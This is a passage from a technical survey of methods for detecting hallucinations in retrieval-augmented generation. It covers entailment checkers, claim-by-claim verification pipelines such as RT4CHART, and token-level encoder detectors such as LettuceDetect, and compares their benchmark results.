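*M* is the entailment model's score. The formula works if one piece contains all the evidence, but it can fail when the evidence is scattered. Yang and Huang tested the claim that CityA is the capital of CountryA. The premise "CityA is a capital city" gave a score of 0.030, and "CityA is a city of CountryA" gave 0.117. With both sentences in one premise, the score rose to 0.632. A checker that takes the maximum of the separate scores gets 0.117 and rejects the claim. The two sentences don't strictly prove the claim, since CityA could be a provincial capital, but most readers would accept the inference.

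### From summary checkers to MiniCheck and HHEM

Researchers first built these checkers for machine-written summaries. FactCC (2020), SummaC (2022) and AlignScore (2023) compared a summary with its source. According to *MiniCheck* (2024), such checkers did poorly on sentences that combine several facts and on facts that depend on several sentences of the source.

MiniCheck used GPT-4 to write training examples with these difficulties. In one of its two methods, GPT-4 wrote a pair of sentences for each fact in a claim, so that only the pair together supported the fact. It then wrote one document containing all the pairs and other documents that each left out one sentence. One document therefore supported the claim while another that looked almost the same did not, and a model could learn the difference only by checking every fact. The training data combined 14,000 synthetic examples with 21,000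 from an existing entailment dataset. The best MiniCheck model, with 770 million parameters, matched GPT-4's accuracy at one four-hundredth of the cost.

Low cost matters because claim checking takes many comparisons. In an example from *MiniCheck*, biographies of 110 to 150 words contain 26 to 41 separate facts, so checking each fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 comparisons. MiniCheck uses a single "unsupported" class for claims that the documents contradict and claims that they neither support nor contradict, because contradictions were rare in its test data. Its output therefore doesn't show which of the two has occurred.

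The test data became a public leaderboard, LLM-AggreFact, which now covers 11 human-labelled datasets, including *RAGTruth*. It ranks checkers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it catches. A larger successor, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, once led with 77.4%, according to Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke MiniCheck*. By mid-November 2026, the top five were all "decision models", which answer a fixed question with a probability and generate no text. Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report in *GauntletScore* that the best of them scored 79.45%. Their commercial product, also called GauntletScore, combines three models and scored 79.51%.

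The MiniCheck family no longer leads, but it trails by only two points, about the width of the 95% confidence interval that Hobbs and Hinson give for their own score. *InFi-Check* (2026) still used MiniCheck as a leading baseline for yes-or-no checking. Decision models may also be useful as a first stage that needs little compute. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) pairs one with a large LLM that takes over some of the claims.

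Balanced accuracy can make a checker look more precise than it is. On the *RAGTruth* portion, GauntletScore accepts 84.9% of supported claims and catches 90.8% of unsupported ones, for a balanced accuracy of 88%. But the portion has 15,102 supported claims and only 1,269 unsupported ones, so the checker wrongly flags about 2,280 claims and correctly flags about 1,150. According to the labels, about two of every three flags are wrong, though some of these are probably real errors that the original annotators missed.

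Vectara's Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) gives an answer a single score for consistency with its source. Vectara has used it since 2023 to rank language models by how often their summaries hallucinate. Hobbs and Hinson report that in the ranking of 22 October 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates between 6.5% and 19.2%, while GPT-4.1 from 2025 had 5.6%. These rates count the summaries that a detector flags, so they include the detector's mistakes. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Vectara's researchers say they added a second ranking because current detectors are limited. In that ranking, an LLM judge works from human-annotated examples.

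In independent tests, the open version of HHEM flagged too many answers and the commercial version too few. Yang and Huang found that the open version caught 95% of the faulty answers in *RAGTruth*, but only 38% of the answers it flagged were faulty. Its F1 was 54.3%, compared with 60.3% for MiniCheck. A program that flagged every answer would have an F1 of about 52%, because a little over a third of the test answers have a labelled error. Yu and colleagues tested Vectara's commercial version on RAGTruth++. Every answer it flagged was faulty, but it missed 73% of the faulty answers. The versions and labels differ, so the two results don't contradict each other, but anyone who uses HHEM should set the threshold on their own documents.

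### Splitting the answer and combining the verdicts

The usual way to check an answer with several statements is to split it into claims, check each one, and combine the verdicts. This approach is called *decompose then verify*, and was established by FActScore (2023), a method for scoring generated biographies.

How finely to split an answer is disputed. *Wyvern* (2026) checks citations against single facts instead of whole sentences, because a source may support only part of a sentence. But *MiniCheck* matched GPT-4's accuracy on whole sentences and found that splitting them further was unnecessary. Splitting a longer text into sentences does seem to help. On news summaries of several sentences, GauntletScore caught 33 of 57 unsupported summaries, while one of its component models caught 21 when it judged each summary as a whole. In eight of the 15 cases that only the full system got right,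 isolating the one wrong detail depended on reading the summary sentence by sentence. Checking whole sentences may therefore be enough for a yes-or-no verdict, but a user who wants to know which part of a sentence is wrong needs smaller claims.

RAGAS, a widely used toolkit for evaluating RAG systems, combines the verdicts as a ratio. As Shen (2026), in *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describes the method, an LLM splits the answer into claims and checks each against the context. Then:

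faithfulness = supported claims / all claims

The context supports two of the five claims in the free-trial answer, so its faithfulness is 0.4.

A ratio can hide a serious error in a long answer. Suppose a system summarises a medicine leaflet in 20 claims. The leaflet supports 19 of them, but the other doubles the maximum dose, so the summary's faithfulness score is 0.95. A second answer has four claims, one of which adds a harmless detail that isn't in the leaflet, and scores 0.75. A team that reviews only answers scoring below 0.8 would check the second answer but send out the summary with the wrong dose.

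The score also depends on how finely the splitter divides the answer. In the free-trial answer, one correct claim is that verified new users can extthe trial once, for seven days. If the splitter divided this into three claims (who can get the extension, how many times, and for how long), the context would support four of seven claims instead of two of five. The score would rise from 0.40 to 0.57 with no change to the answer.

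A stricter rule is to fail the whole answer if any claim fails. This catches the wrong dose however many correct claims surround it, but false alarms become more likely as the number of claims grows. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, independently of one another, an answer with 20 correct claims has only a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of passing. The rule is therefore practical only if the checker is accurate, the answers are short, or people review the flagged claims.

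### RT4CHART step by step

RT4CHART, a claim checker from Yu and colleagues, uses the strict rule. It needs no training of its own because an ordinary LLM splits the answer into claims and judges them.

1. **Split the answer.** The LLM splits each sentence into self-contained claims. It has instructions to keep negations, quantities, dates and words such as "may". It sees only the answer, so the context cannot influence how it words the claims.
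2. **Check each claim locally.** A program cuts the context into overlapping chunks, by default 25 sentences long with 10 sentences shared between neighbours. The LLM compares every claim with every chunk and labels it entailed, contradicted or baseless.
3. **Merge the chunk labels.** If any chunk contradicts the claim, the merged label is "contradicted". Otherwise, one chunk that entails the claim is enough for "entailed". If no chunk does either, the label is "baseless".
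4. **Check again with the full context.** The LLM now compares each claim with the entire context. If the merged label was entailed or contradicted, the prompt also points to the relevant chunk as a hint. For a baseless claim there is no hint, and the LLM searches from scratch. Either way, it must extract the evidence again from the full text before it gives the final label.
5. **Combine the claims.** The answer counts as contradicted if any claim is contradicted, as baseless if any remaining claim is baseless, and as entailed only if every claim is.

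The overlap in step 2 makes it less likely that two neighbouring sentences that belong together end up in different chunks. The merging rule in step 3 is risky because a contradiction in one chunk overrides support in another. For example, if a policy also described a paid plan with a 30-day term, a chunk with only that passage might appear to contradict the claim that the free trial lasts 14 days. Only the full-context check could then correct the mistake.

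To show the steps on the free-trial policy, Yu and colleagues shrink the chunks to two sentences with an overlap of one:

| Claim | *s*₀, *s*₁ | *s*₁, *s*₂ | *s*₂, *s*₃ | Merged label | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to all users | Contradicted | Contradicted | Baseless | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| No verification needed | Contradicted | Contradicted | Baseless | Contradicted | Contradicted |
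| Trial lasts 14 days | Baseless | Entailed | Entailed | Entailed | Entailed |
| One 7-day extension for verified new users | Baseless | Baseless | Baseless | Baseless | Entailed |
| Includes priority email support | Baseless | Baseless | Baseless | Baseless | Baseless |

The extension claim needs three sentences, *s*₀, *s*₁ and *s*₃, and no chunk contains all of them, so every local comparison returns "baseless". The full-context check includes all three and changes the label to "entailed". The email-support claim goes through the same check and remains "baseless". With the default chunk size, all four sentences would fit in one chunk, and the local check could have found the support for the extension claim without the full-context check.

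### How well RT4CHART works

Yu and colleagues tested RT4CHART with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on the two re-annotated versions of *RAGTruth*. They compared it with HHEM, the encoder LettuceDetect, and MetaQA and SelfCheckGPT, which test an answer against altered or resampled versions of it. They adapted the last two to treat only the supplied context as evidence.

| Detector | RAGTruth++ precision | Recall | F1 | RAGTruth-Enhance precision | Recall | F1 |
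|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT4CHART | 0.845 | 0.718 | 0.776 | 0.781 | 0.920 | 0.845 |
| HHEM (commercial) | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.424 | 0.894 | 0.608 | 0.724 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.921 | 0.233 | 0.371 | 0.907 | 0.545 | 0.681 |
| MetaQA | 0.941 | 0.216 | 0.352 | 0.853 | 0.102 | 0.182 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.843 | 0.143 | 0.244 | 1.000 | 0.167 | 0.286 |

RT4CHART has the best F1 on both, mainly because it misses far fewer faulty answers. But most of its lead over the baselines comes from having an LLM compare the answer with the context at all, rather than from checking each claim. In a separate ablation (a test with parts of the system removed), Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the context and answer in a single prompt and asked it to find the hallucinations. This scored 0.727 on RAGTruth++, compared with 0.424 for the best baseline in the table and 0.776 for the full pipeline. The pipeline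 therefore adds about 0.05, which is more than the variation between repeated runs (a standard deviation of 0.014 over three runs).

About 60% of the answers in RAGTruth-Enhance contain an error, so a program that flagged every answer would have an F1 of 0.75, higher than any baseline's score. RT4CHART's 0.845 is clearly better, but its precision and recall imply that it wrongly flags roughly two in five of the answers without errors.

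Claim checking helps much more with locating hallucinations. On RAGTruth++, the pipeline scored 0.404 in span-F1, while the single prompt scored 0.081. The single prompt leaves out both the splitting and the chunk-by-chunk checking, so the comparison doesn't show which of them helps. It also tests only one prompt, with a model that wasn't trained to mark spans. Language models trained to do so perform much better.

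On RAGTruth-Enhance, RT4CHART's span-F1 is 47.5%, against 41.9% for LettuceDetect. RT4CHART finds 58.6% of the faulty text, compared with LettuceDetect's 29.4%, but only 39.9% of what it marks is faulty, compared with 72.7% for LettuceDetect. A reviewer who wants to find as much of the faulty text as possible would prefer RT4CHART, despite its false alarms.

#### What each step contributes

The full-context check raised F1 on RAGTruth++ from 0.740 to 0.776 and made no difference on RAGTruth-Enhance. Recall rose from 0.655 to 0.718 on RAGTruth++ and from 0.881 to 0.920 on RAGTruth-Enhance, while precision fell slightly on both. On balance, then, the second check found more errors in answers that had passed the first. Yu and colleagues attribute the F1 gain to evidence scattered across chunks, as in the extension claim, but recovering a supported claim removes a false alarm, which should raise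 precision. The second check may help mainly as a second reading, especially for question answering, where many contexts are short enough to fit in one default chunk.

The size of the chunks matters more. The table shows the results on RAGTruth-Enhance, with the number of chunks that each setting would produce from a context of 40 sentences:

| Sentences per chunk | Overlap | Chunks from 40 sentences | Precision | Recall | F1 |
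|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 | 6 | 0.636 | 0.895 | 0.743 |
| 15 | 5 | 4 | 0.679 | 0.907 | 0.777 |
| 25 | 5 | 2 | 0.768 | 0.904 | 0.830 |
| 25 | 10 | 2 | 0.772 | 0.921 | 0.840 |
| 35 | 5 | 2 | 0.778 | 0.909 | 0.838 |
| 35 | 10 | 2 | 0.771 | 0.902 | 0.831 |

Precision drops as the number of chunks grows, while recall barely changes. The merging rule would produce this pattern, because a single mistaken "contradicted" label overrides the labels from all the other chunks, and each extra chunk adds another chance of that mistake. Shorter chunks also separate more sentences that belong together. The full-context check evidently doesn't correct all of the resulting errors.

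How the answer is split into claims hardly affects the verdict. When the LLM extracted claims from the whole answer at once, F1 was 0.839, compared with 0.844 when it worked sentence by sentence. Precision was somewhat higher and recall somewhat lower. But with whole-answer extraction, the system doesn't record which sentence each claim came from, so it can't mark anything in the answer. Yu and colleagues chose sentence-by-sentence splitting mainly for this reason.

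#### A different judge, and the cost

Yu and colleagues also replaced GPT-4o mini with GLM-4.7, a stronger and more expensive open-weight model, and describe performance as broadly stable. F1 rose from 0.776 to 0.887 on RAGTruth++ but fell from 0.845 to 0.795 on RAGTruth-Enhance, where GLM-4.7 caught 99.2% of the faulty answers with a precision of 66.3%. At an error rate of 60%, this means it flagged about nine answers in ten, including three-quarters of the clean ones. Some of those flags may be real errors that even the new labels miss. Still, a checker that flags nearly everything does little to help decide which answers to review, and the strict rule makes this likely when the judge flags small discrepancies.

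Checking all 2,675 answers with GPT-4o mini cost $27.93, or about one cent per answer. At that price, a team can easily afford to rerun the check whenever it changes its prompt, search component or model, as Yu and colleagues suggest. Checking every answer from a service that produces 100,000 a day would cost about $1,000 a day.

### Where claim checking goes wrong

Splitting an answer into claims can change its meaning. If an answer says that a drug "may reduce" symptoms "in adults" and the splitter drops either phrase, the judge checks a claim the answer never made. RT4CHART's instructions guard against this, but Yu and colleagues report that the judge sometimes makes a similar mistake, accepting a firm claim when the source is tentative, as long as the topic is the same. Many of the spans they added to *RAGTruth* are errors of this kind.

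Even the free-trial example contains such a shift. Under *s*₃, eligible users may *request* an extension, but in the answer they can *receive* one. Yu and colleagues label the claim entailed, although a request might be refused.

RT4CHART also flags some faithful answers, particularly when the context repeats itself, contains conflicting passages or spells the same thing in different ways. Conflicting passages are a problem for any claim checker, since one passage may entail a claim and another contradict it. Giving priority to the contradiction is cautious, but it may let an outdated document override the current one.

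Span precision is low because RT4CHART often marks the whole sentence that a faulty claim came from. The free-trial answer is one sentence of 216 characters, and its three faulty claims take up 100 of them. Marking the whole sentence also highlights the two correct claims, giving a recall of 1, a precision of 0.46 and an F1 of 0.63. The system lists the five verdicts separately, so a reviewer can work out which words are wrong, but a program that deletes or corrects the marked text could not.

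### Matching names and numbers

One response is to check units smaller than a claim. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, check the individual names, numbers and noun phrases in an answer. Their method finds the most relevant stretch of the context for each one and computes three scores:

- The identity score is 1 if the phrase appears word for word in the evidence, and otherwise depends on how many words they share.
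- The meaning score is the similarity between the embeddings of the phrase and the evidence, which allows for paraphrase.
- The number score is the count of numbers found in both the phrase and the evidence, divided by the count found in either.

The level of support is a weighted sum of the three scores. The weights depend on the type of phrase, so the number score counts for more when the phrase is a quantity. Simple rules detect conflicting dates, numbers and relations, and any conflict lowers the total.

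The method then tests whether the support is stable by recomputing the score after removing the best piece of evidence, and after stripping out capitals and punctuation, extra spaces, or symbols. If the score drops sharply, the match may have been a coincidence. Finally, Jia and colleagues fine-tune a language model on the results to copy out an answer and tag the unsupported phrases. They use this model to check answers in their experiments.

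They report results as AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen faulty answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen clean one (0.5 is chance). On *RAGTruth*, their fine-tuned version of LLaMA2-13B scored 0.879, compared with 0.757 for RAGAS and 0.846 for the strongest competitor, a method that uses a model's internal states. In their ablation, removing the stability test reduced performance the most.

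However, the stability test may penalize correct claims that only one sentence supports. In the free-trial policy, only *s*₂ gives the length of the trial. If the method removes *s*₂, nothing supports "14 days", so the correct claim looks fragile. Contracts and policies often state each rule only once.

Matching also has trouble when the right number is attached to the wrong thing. In the example where the source reports that 100 people fell ill, 95 passengers and 5 crew, the model wrongly wrote "100 passengers". The one number in that phrase matches one of the three in the evidence, so the number score is 1/3. The correct phrase, "95 passengers", gets the same score. Both words of the wrong phrase also occur in the source, so the identity score would not help much. The method's central scores therefore miss the error, though the conflict rules or the fine-tuned model might still catch it.

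Jia and colleagues tag individual phrases, which could address the problem of whole-sentence spans. But they tested only whether the detector flags the right answers, not how often the tags are in the right place.

### Linking evidence across passages

For claims that need several passages, Yang and Huang group related passages before the entailment check. Their program cuts the retrieved documents into segments, converts each to an embedding, and links segments that are closer together than average. It then counts how many of the shortest paths through this network use each link. Heavily used links tend to connect separate clusters of text, and the program merges segments along these links first, up to 1,024 tokens per group. A small entailment model scores the answer against each group, and the final score is the average of these scores, weighted by each group's relevance.

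In one of their examples, the question is what position the manager of the football club Tianjin Quanjian previously held, and the answer is "Captain". One passage identifies the manager as Fabio Cannavaro, and another describes Cannavaro as a former captain. No single passage scored above 0.115, which is below the threshold of 0.4. After the program merged the two passages, the score was 0.842.

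To test the method at scale, Yang and Huang built a benchmark of questions that each require two documents. On average, half of the answers are correct and the rest were made up by an LLM, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The open version of HHEM scored 52.9% without the linked evidence and 82.4% with it. MiniCheck, whose training data contained many facts that depend on two sentences, already scored 80.6% without the evidence and rose to 85.6% with it. On the hardest questions, linking lowered the score of an entailment model with 11 billion parameters from 81.1% to 80.2%. Linking is therefore most useful for small models. A larger model can often connect the passages unaided, provided they fit in its input.

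The results on *RAGTruth* are less convincing. Yang and Huang report an overall F1 of 72.2%, with strong scores for question answering and summaries. Precision on data-to-text writing was only 39.7%. About 64% of those answers are faulty, so flagging answers at random would have been more precise. They attribute the weak result to the Yelp records, whose fields have little surrounding text for judging similarity. The reported overall recall of 69.0% is also hard to reconcile with the figures for each task. Data-to-text writing contains most of the faulty answers, so its recall of 42.4% would bring overall recall down to about 54%.

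The method also returns one score per answer, so it doesn't help locate the error. Because the score is an average over groups, strong support from one group can hide a contradiction in another, much as the RAGAS ratio can hide one bad claim.

Yang and Huang use similarity only to decide which passages belong together, and use an entailment model for the verdict. Shen uses similarity for the verdict too. Shen's program links a sentence of the answer to a passage if their embeddings are similar enough, and gives the answer a high score if its sentences are well connected. On the 875 question-answering responses in Shen's *RAGTruth* test set, the program's pooled AUROC was 0.556, barely better than chance.

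For the three Llama 2 models, grounded answers had higher similarity scores than hallucinated ones, as intended, but for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B, hallucinated answers scored higher. GPT-4, for example, added an unsupported step when explaining how to clean under a laptop's keys, but its wording followed the passages so closely that the answer received the maximum score. The reversal is weak evidence about GPT-4 in general, because only about six of its answers in the test set were hallucinated. It also disappears at higher similarity thresholds. The laptop example still shows how a similarity check can miss an error, and Shen recommends passing such fluent answers to an entailment model.

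## Classifying each word of the answer with small encoder models

An encoder can read the context, the question and the answer together and label every word of the answer in a single pass. This technique, called token classification, needs much less computing power than claim checking, which runs a model many times for one answer because it compares every claim with the context. Token classification also returns the exact position of each error it finds. Its weakness is that the encoder learns what counts as an error entirely from labelled examples.

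### From text to marked spans

Kovács and Recski (2025), in *LettuceDetect*, introduced an open-source detector of this kind, which works in four steps:

1. A program joins the context, the question and the answer into one sequence, with markers between them, and splits it into tokens.
2. The encoder converts each token into a list of numbers that depends on all the other tokens, both before and after it. The numbers for a word in the answer therefore also reflect the related passages in the context.
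3. A small classification layer turns the numbers for each answer token into a probability that the token is hallucinated.
4. The program marks every token with a probability above 0.5 and merges neighbouring marked tokens into spans.

For training, each answer token has a label *y*, which is 1 if the annotators marked it as hallucinated and 0 if they did not. The usual loss (the measure of error that training reduces) is cross-entropy. For an answer of *n* tokens with predicted probabilities *p*ᵢ:

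loss = −(1/*n*) Σ [*y*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ + (1 − *y*ᵢ) log(1 − *p*ᵢ)]

The sum leaves out the context and question tokens, which have no labels. They still affect the result, because the prediction for each answer token depends on them.

Kovács and Recski illustrate the task with a *RAGTruth* answer about quartiles, the three values that divide a set of data into quarters. According to the retrieved passage, the third quartile "splits lowest 75% (or highest 25%) of data". The model wrote that it "splits the highest 75% of the data", and the annotators marked "highest 75%" as an evident conflict. A good classifier might give "highest" a probability of 0.93, "75" 0.88 and "%" 0.81, and all the surrounding tokens less than 0.2. Step 4 would then return exactly the labelled span. Searching the passage for the same words would miss this error, because "highest" and "75%" both occur there, though not together.

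The same answer calls the median "the middle value of the lower half", although the passage correctly describes the median as dividing the data in half. This second error has no label in the published example, perhaps because the annotators missed it.

Spans can also be too wide. In an example from KR Labs' *LettuceDetect* documentation, the context gives the population of France as 67 million, but the answer gives it as 69 million. The detector marks the entire 40-character sentence with a confidence of 0.99. If the label covered only "69", this span would have a precision of 0.05.

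### Fitting the context into the encoder

The length of RAG inputs has long been a problem for encoders. The original design compares every token with every other, so doubling the text quadruples the number of comparisons. BERT, the 2018 model that most later encoders build on, accepted only 512 tokens.

Luna (Belyi, Friel and colleagues, 2024), a detector from the company Galileo, works around the limit by splitting the context into pieces. It is based on DeBERTa, an encoder with 440 million parameters. Each piece goes into a 512-token window along with the whole question and the whole answer. If the question has 20 tokens and the answer has 200, that leaves 292 tokens for context, so a contract of 10,000 tokens needs 35 windows. Together, these windows take about an eleventh of the comparisons that one pass over the full text would need.

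The difficulty is to combine the windows. Belyi and colleagues use an answer stating that Washington, D.C., the capital of the US, was founded in 1791. One window supports the part about the capital and another supports the date, but no window supports the whole answer. With invented probabilities of support:

| Part of the answer | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
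| The capital of the US | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Founded in 1791 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Lowest in the window | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | |

A detector that judged the whole answer in each window would get at most 0.10 and raise a false alarm. Luna takes the highest support for each token across the windows first, and only then the lowest value among the tokens. If *p*ⱼⁱ is the support for token *j* in window *i*, the probability that the answer contains a hallucination is

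*P* = 1 − minⱼ maxᵢ *p*ⱼⁱ

In the example, this is 1 − 0.92 = 0.08, and the answer passes.

Belyi and colleagues tested the method on questions about full-length legal contracts. Luna performed 13% worse on contexts of 5,000 to 16,000 tokens than on those under 5,000, and 32% worse on contexts over 16,000. A version that judged the whole answer in each window performed 21% and 44% worse. The method still fails when a single word depends on evidence from two windows. Taking the highest support also biases it toward accepting claims, the opposite of RT4CHART, in which one contradicting chunk overrides all the others. If one window describes a paid plan with a 30-day term, it may support a false claim that the free trial lasts 30 days, even when another window gives the correct length.

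LettuceDetect avoids splitting its input into windows by using ModernBERT, a 2024 encoder that accepts up to 8,192 tokens. ModernBERT reduces computation by alternating between layers that compare each token only with its neighbours and layers that compare it with the whole text. Kovács and Recski trained LettuceDetect with a limit of 4,096 tokens, which is enough for all of *RAGTruth*, where the longest example has 2,632 tokens. The median is 741, so more than half of the examples would not fit into 512 tokens. Longer inputs still have to be cut, and the longest contexts in TRIVIA+, at 94,000 characters, would exceed even ModernBERT's full limit.

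### How well LettuceDetect works

Kovács and Recski trained a base model with 150 million parameters and a large one with 396 million on the original *RAGTruth* labels. They ignored the four error types and kept only the distinction between hallucinated and supported text. The table gives F1 scores on the *RAGTruth* test set:

| Task | Answer-level, base | Answer-level, large | Span-F1, base | Span-F1, large |
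|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 65.5 | 70.2 | 61.5 | 64.4 |
| Data-to-text writing | 87.9 | 88.5 | 57.4 | 60.0 |
| Summarisation | 50.5 | 59.7 | 36.7 | 44.6 |
| All | 76.1 | 79.2 | 55.4 | 58.9 |

LettuceDetect-large is most informatively compared with a version of Llama-2-13B that Niu and colleagues fine-tuned on the same corpus, which scored 78.7 at the answer level and 52.7 in span-F1. LettuceDetect-large matched it on whole answers and located hallucinations more accurately, with about a thirtieth of the parameters. Luna scored 65.4 at the answer level, but that gap can't be attributed to LettuceDetect's longer input alone, because Luna was not trained on *RAGTruth* and its training labels, written by GPT-4, covered whole sentences.

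The high answer-level score for data-to-text writing is less impressive than it looks, because about 64% of the test answers for that task are faulty. A program that flagged every answer would have an F1 of 78.

LettuceDetect-large performs worst on summaries, where it finds only 35.5% of the hallucinated text, compared with 62.1% in question answering. Summaries contain only 14% of the corpus's labelled spans, so the model has fewer errors to learn from. The task also seems inherently hard, since the fine-tuned Llama-2-13B did even worse, with a span-F1 of 38.6. Moving from the base to the large model adds eight points in summarisation, but only about three in each of the other tasks.

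The main practical advantage of these models is speed. Kovács and Recski report 30 to 60 examples a second on a single GPU. At that rate, checking 100,000 answers takes between half an hour and an hour. Checking the same number with RT4CHART would cost about $1,000.

### Errors missing from the training labels

In the tests by Yu and colleagues on RAGTruth++, LettuceDetect combined high precision with an answer-level recall of only 0.233.

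The loss function may explain the observed combination of high precision and low recall. Suppose that annotators marked only a share *s* of the errors of some kind, and that nothing in the text shows which ones they noticed. The loss is then lowest when the classifier gives every such error a probability of *s*. The re-annotation in RAGTruth-Enhance implies an *s* of about 0.32, so a classifier that had learned the labels perfectly would miss all of these errors at the 0.5 threshold. It would still catch obvious errors, which annotators nearly always mark. This explanation assumes that the training labels have the same gaps as the test labels.

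If this explanation is right, a lower threshold would catch some of the missed errors but also cause more false alarms. It would not help with errors that the annotators almost never marked, which require better labels.

### Text unlike the training data

LettuceDetect also does badly on material that differs from *RAGTruth*. On answers containing software code, Kovács and colleagues measured a span-F1 of 0.17 for the large model. It found 37% of the faulty text, but only 11% of what it marked was wrong. Its answer-level F1 was 0.68, but flagging every answer would score 0.67 because half of them contain an error. The poor results are partly due to the different task. A correct code change consists largely of new lines that are not in the context but are acceptable because the user asked for them, and *RAGTruth* contains no such cases.

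Other tests show the same weakness on ordinary text. *RAGognizer* (2026) tested the large model on three question-answering datasets and reported token-level AUROCs of 95.6, 61.0 and 69.0, where 50 is chance. *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a collection of span-level tests from several tasks, found LettuceDetect strong on the parts taken from *RAGTruth* and weak elsewhere. The one exception was a summarisation dataset in which 91% of the answers contain errors, so marking too much text lowers the score only slightly.

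In *ToolHACE*, Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) examined answers based on the output of software tools, such as a service that returns analysts' ratings for a share. They trained ModernBERT-large on *RAGTruth*, as Kovács and Recski had done, and tested it on these answers. Its span-F1 was 55.2 on unsupported additions but 10.7 on statements that contradicted the tool's output. After training on *ToolHACE*'s own examples, the same encoder scored 64.0 and 59.3, so it could learn to find contradictions that it missed when trained on *RAGTruth*. These higher scores may be somewhat inflated, because the same procedures created the training and test examples. Ivanov and colleagues found and removed one telltale pattern, a stock phrase that ended 99% of the examples of one error type.

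#### A broader successor

Kovács and colleagues responded by training on more kinds of text. Their LettuceDetect-mmBERT-base (2026) uses the same method as the original but builds on mmBERT, a multilingual relative of ModernBERT. It has 307 million parameters and accepts 8,192 tokens. They trained it on the mixture of edited answers, *RAGTruth* and PsiloQA described earlier, which contains 145,250 examples.

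On code, span-F1 rose from 0.17 to 0.508, mainly because precision rose from 0.11 to 0.62. The new model scored 0.642 on the whole test set. By source, it scored 0.751 on README files, 0.714 on PsiloQA, 0.708 on Wikipedia, 0.588 on tool output and 0.579 on research papers. On *RAGTruth* it scored 0.528, below the 0.589 of the older and somewhat larger LettuceDetect-large, so a team that checks only English answers against ordinary documents may gain nothing by switching. LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B, a generative model that Kovács and colleagues trained on the same data, beat the encoder on every source.

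The gains from training on PsiloQA are clearer in languages other than English. Rykov and colleagues tested the English-trained LettuceDetect-base on PsiloQA and measured an IoU of 43.3 in English and 17.0 in Hindi. An mmBERT-base model fine-tuned on PsiloQA reached 70.7 in English and 61.2 in Hindi. Training one model on all 14 languages, instead of a separate model for each, raised the IoU in every language except English. In German, which has the fewest examples, it rose from 39.7 to 55.0.

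PsiloQA does not quite represent RAG, however. Rykov and colleagues had models answer from memory, without any passage, and then had GPT-4o mark where the answers disagreed with Wikipedia. This produced real errors of recall, but a model that misreads a passage may make different ones.

Others have adapted the method to individual languages. *Turk-LettuceDetect* (2025) trained Turkish detectors on a machine translation of *RAGTruth*. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) compared several encoders on Danish and German. mmBERT-small performed best in both, so the paper chose it as the basis for detectors in other European languages.

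### Explaining a flag

For each span, LettuceDetect returns a position and a confidence score, but neither a reason nor the relevant passage from the context.

KR Labs' *lettucedect-v2-taxonomy-head*, an add-on to the mmBERT detector, partly explains why a span was marked by naming the type of error. It converts the span to an embedding, compares this with the embeddings of short written descriptions of error types, and picks the closest, such as "contradiction, numerical". When given correctly marked spans, it chose the right one of three categories 82% of the time. On the detector's own spans, span-F1 was 0.642 when categories were ignored and 0.461 when only spans with the right category counted. The category does not show which sentence of the context conflicts with the answer.

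#### Predicting hidden words from the context

*Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (Yamada and Arase, 2026) presents a detector that also points to evidence in the input. It is based on the idea that a hidden word in a faithful answer should be recoverable from the context, while a hallucinated word should be harder to recover.

In training, a program divides each answer into short phrases, such as "was charged" or "to Syria", and replaces some of them with a pair of mask markers, one for the start of the phrase and one for the end. ModernBERT-large reads the context together with the masked answer and produces an embedding for every token. The program then looks for the stretch of context, from token *k* to token *l*, that best matches the hidden phrase:

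confidence = max over *k* ≤ *l* of [sim(*m*ₛ, *d*ₖ) + sim(*m*ₑ, *d*ₗ)]

Here *m*ₛ and *m*ₑ are the embeddings of the start and end markers, *d*ₖ and *d*ₗ are those of the context tokens, and sim is cosine similarity, which is at most 1. Training pushes the confidence above 1.4 for faithful phrases and below 0.8 for hallucinated ones. It requires labels for hallucinated text, but not for which part of the context matches which part of the answer.

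To check a new answer, the program hides one token at a time and finds the most similar token in the context. It flags the hidden token if the similarity is below 0.68, and uses the matching token as evidence whether or not it flags the hidden token. In one example, an answer applied a disability law to employers with "twenty" or more employees, while the passage gave "four to fifteen". The program matched "twenty" to "four" with a similarity of only 0.471, so it flagged the error and located the correct figure.

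Yamada and Arase tested the method on two of the three *RAGTruth* tasks, leaving out data-to-text writing because its input is not ordinary prose. They compared it with LettuceDetect-large and with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that they fine-tuned to list faulty spans:

| Method | QA precision | QA recall | QA span-F1 | Summary precision | Summary recall | Summary span-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
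| Masked prediction | 40.9 | 82.7 | 54.8 | 42.8 | 38.0 | 40.3 |
| LettuceDetect-large | 66.9 | 62.1 | 64.4 | 60.2 | 35.5 | 44.6 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 45.0 | 35.6 | 39.8 | 64.1 | 37.9 | 47.6 |

In question answering, masked prediction finds far more of the hallucinated text than the other methods do, but it also produces many false alarms. In summaries, its recall is barely higher than theirs.

The method's recall depends heavily on the type of error. Across summarization and question answering, it found 76% of evident baseless text and 83% of subtle baseless text, but only 16% of evident conflicts and 18% of subtle ones. Conflicts make up a third of the hallucinated text in the summaries but only 7% in question answering, which explains part of the difference in recall between the two tasks.

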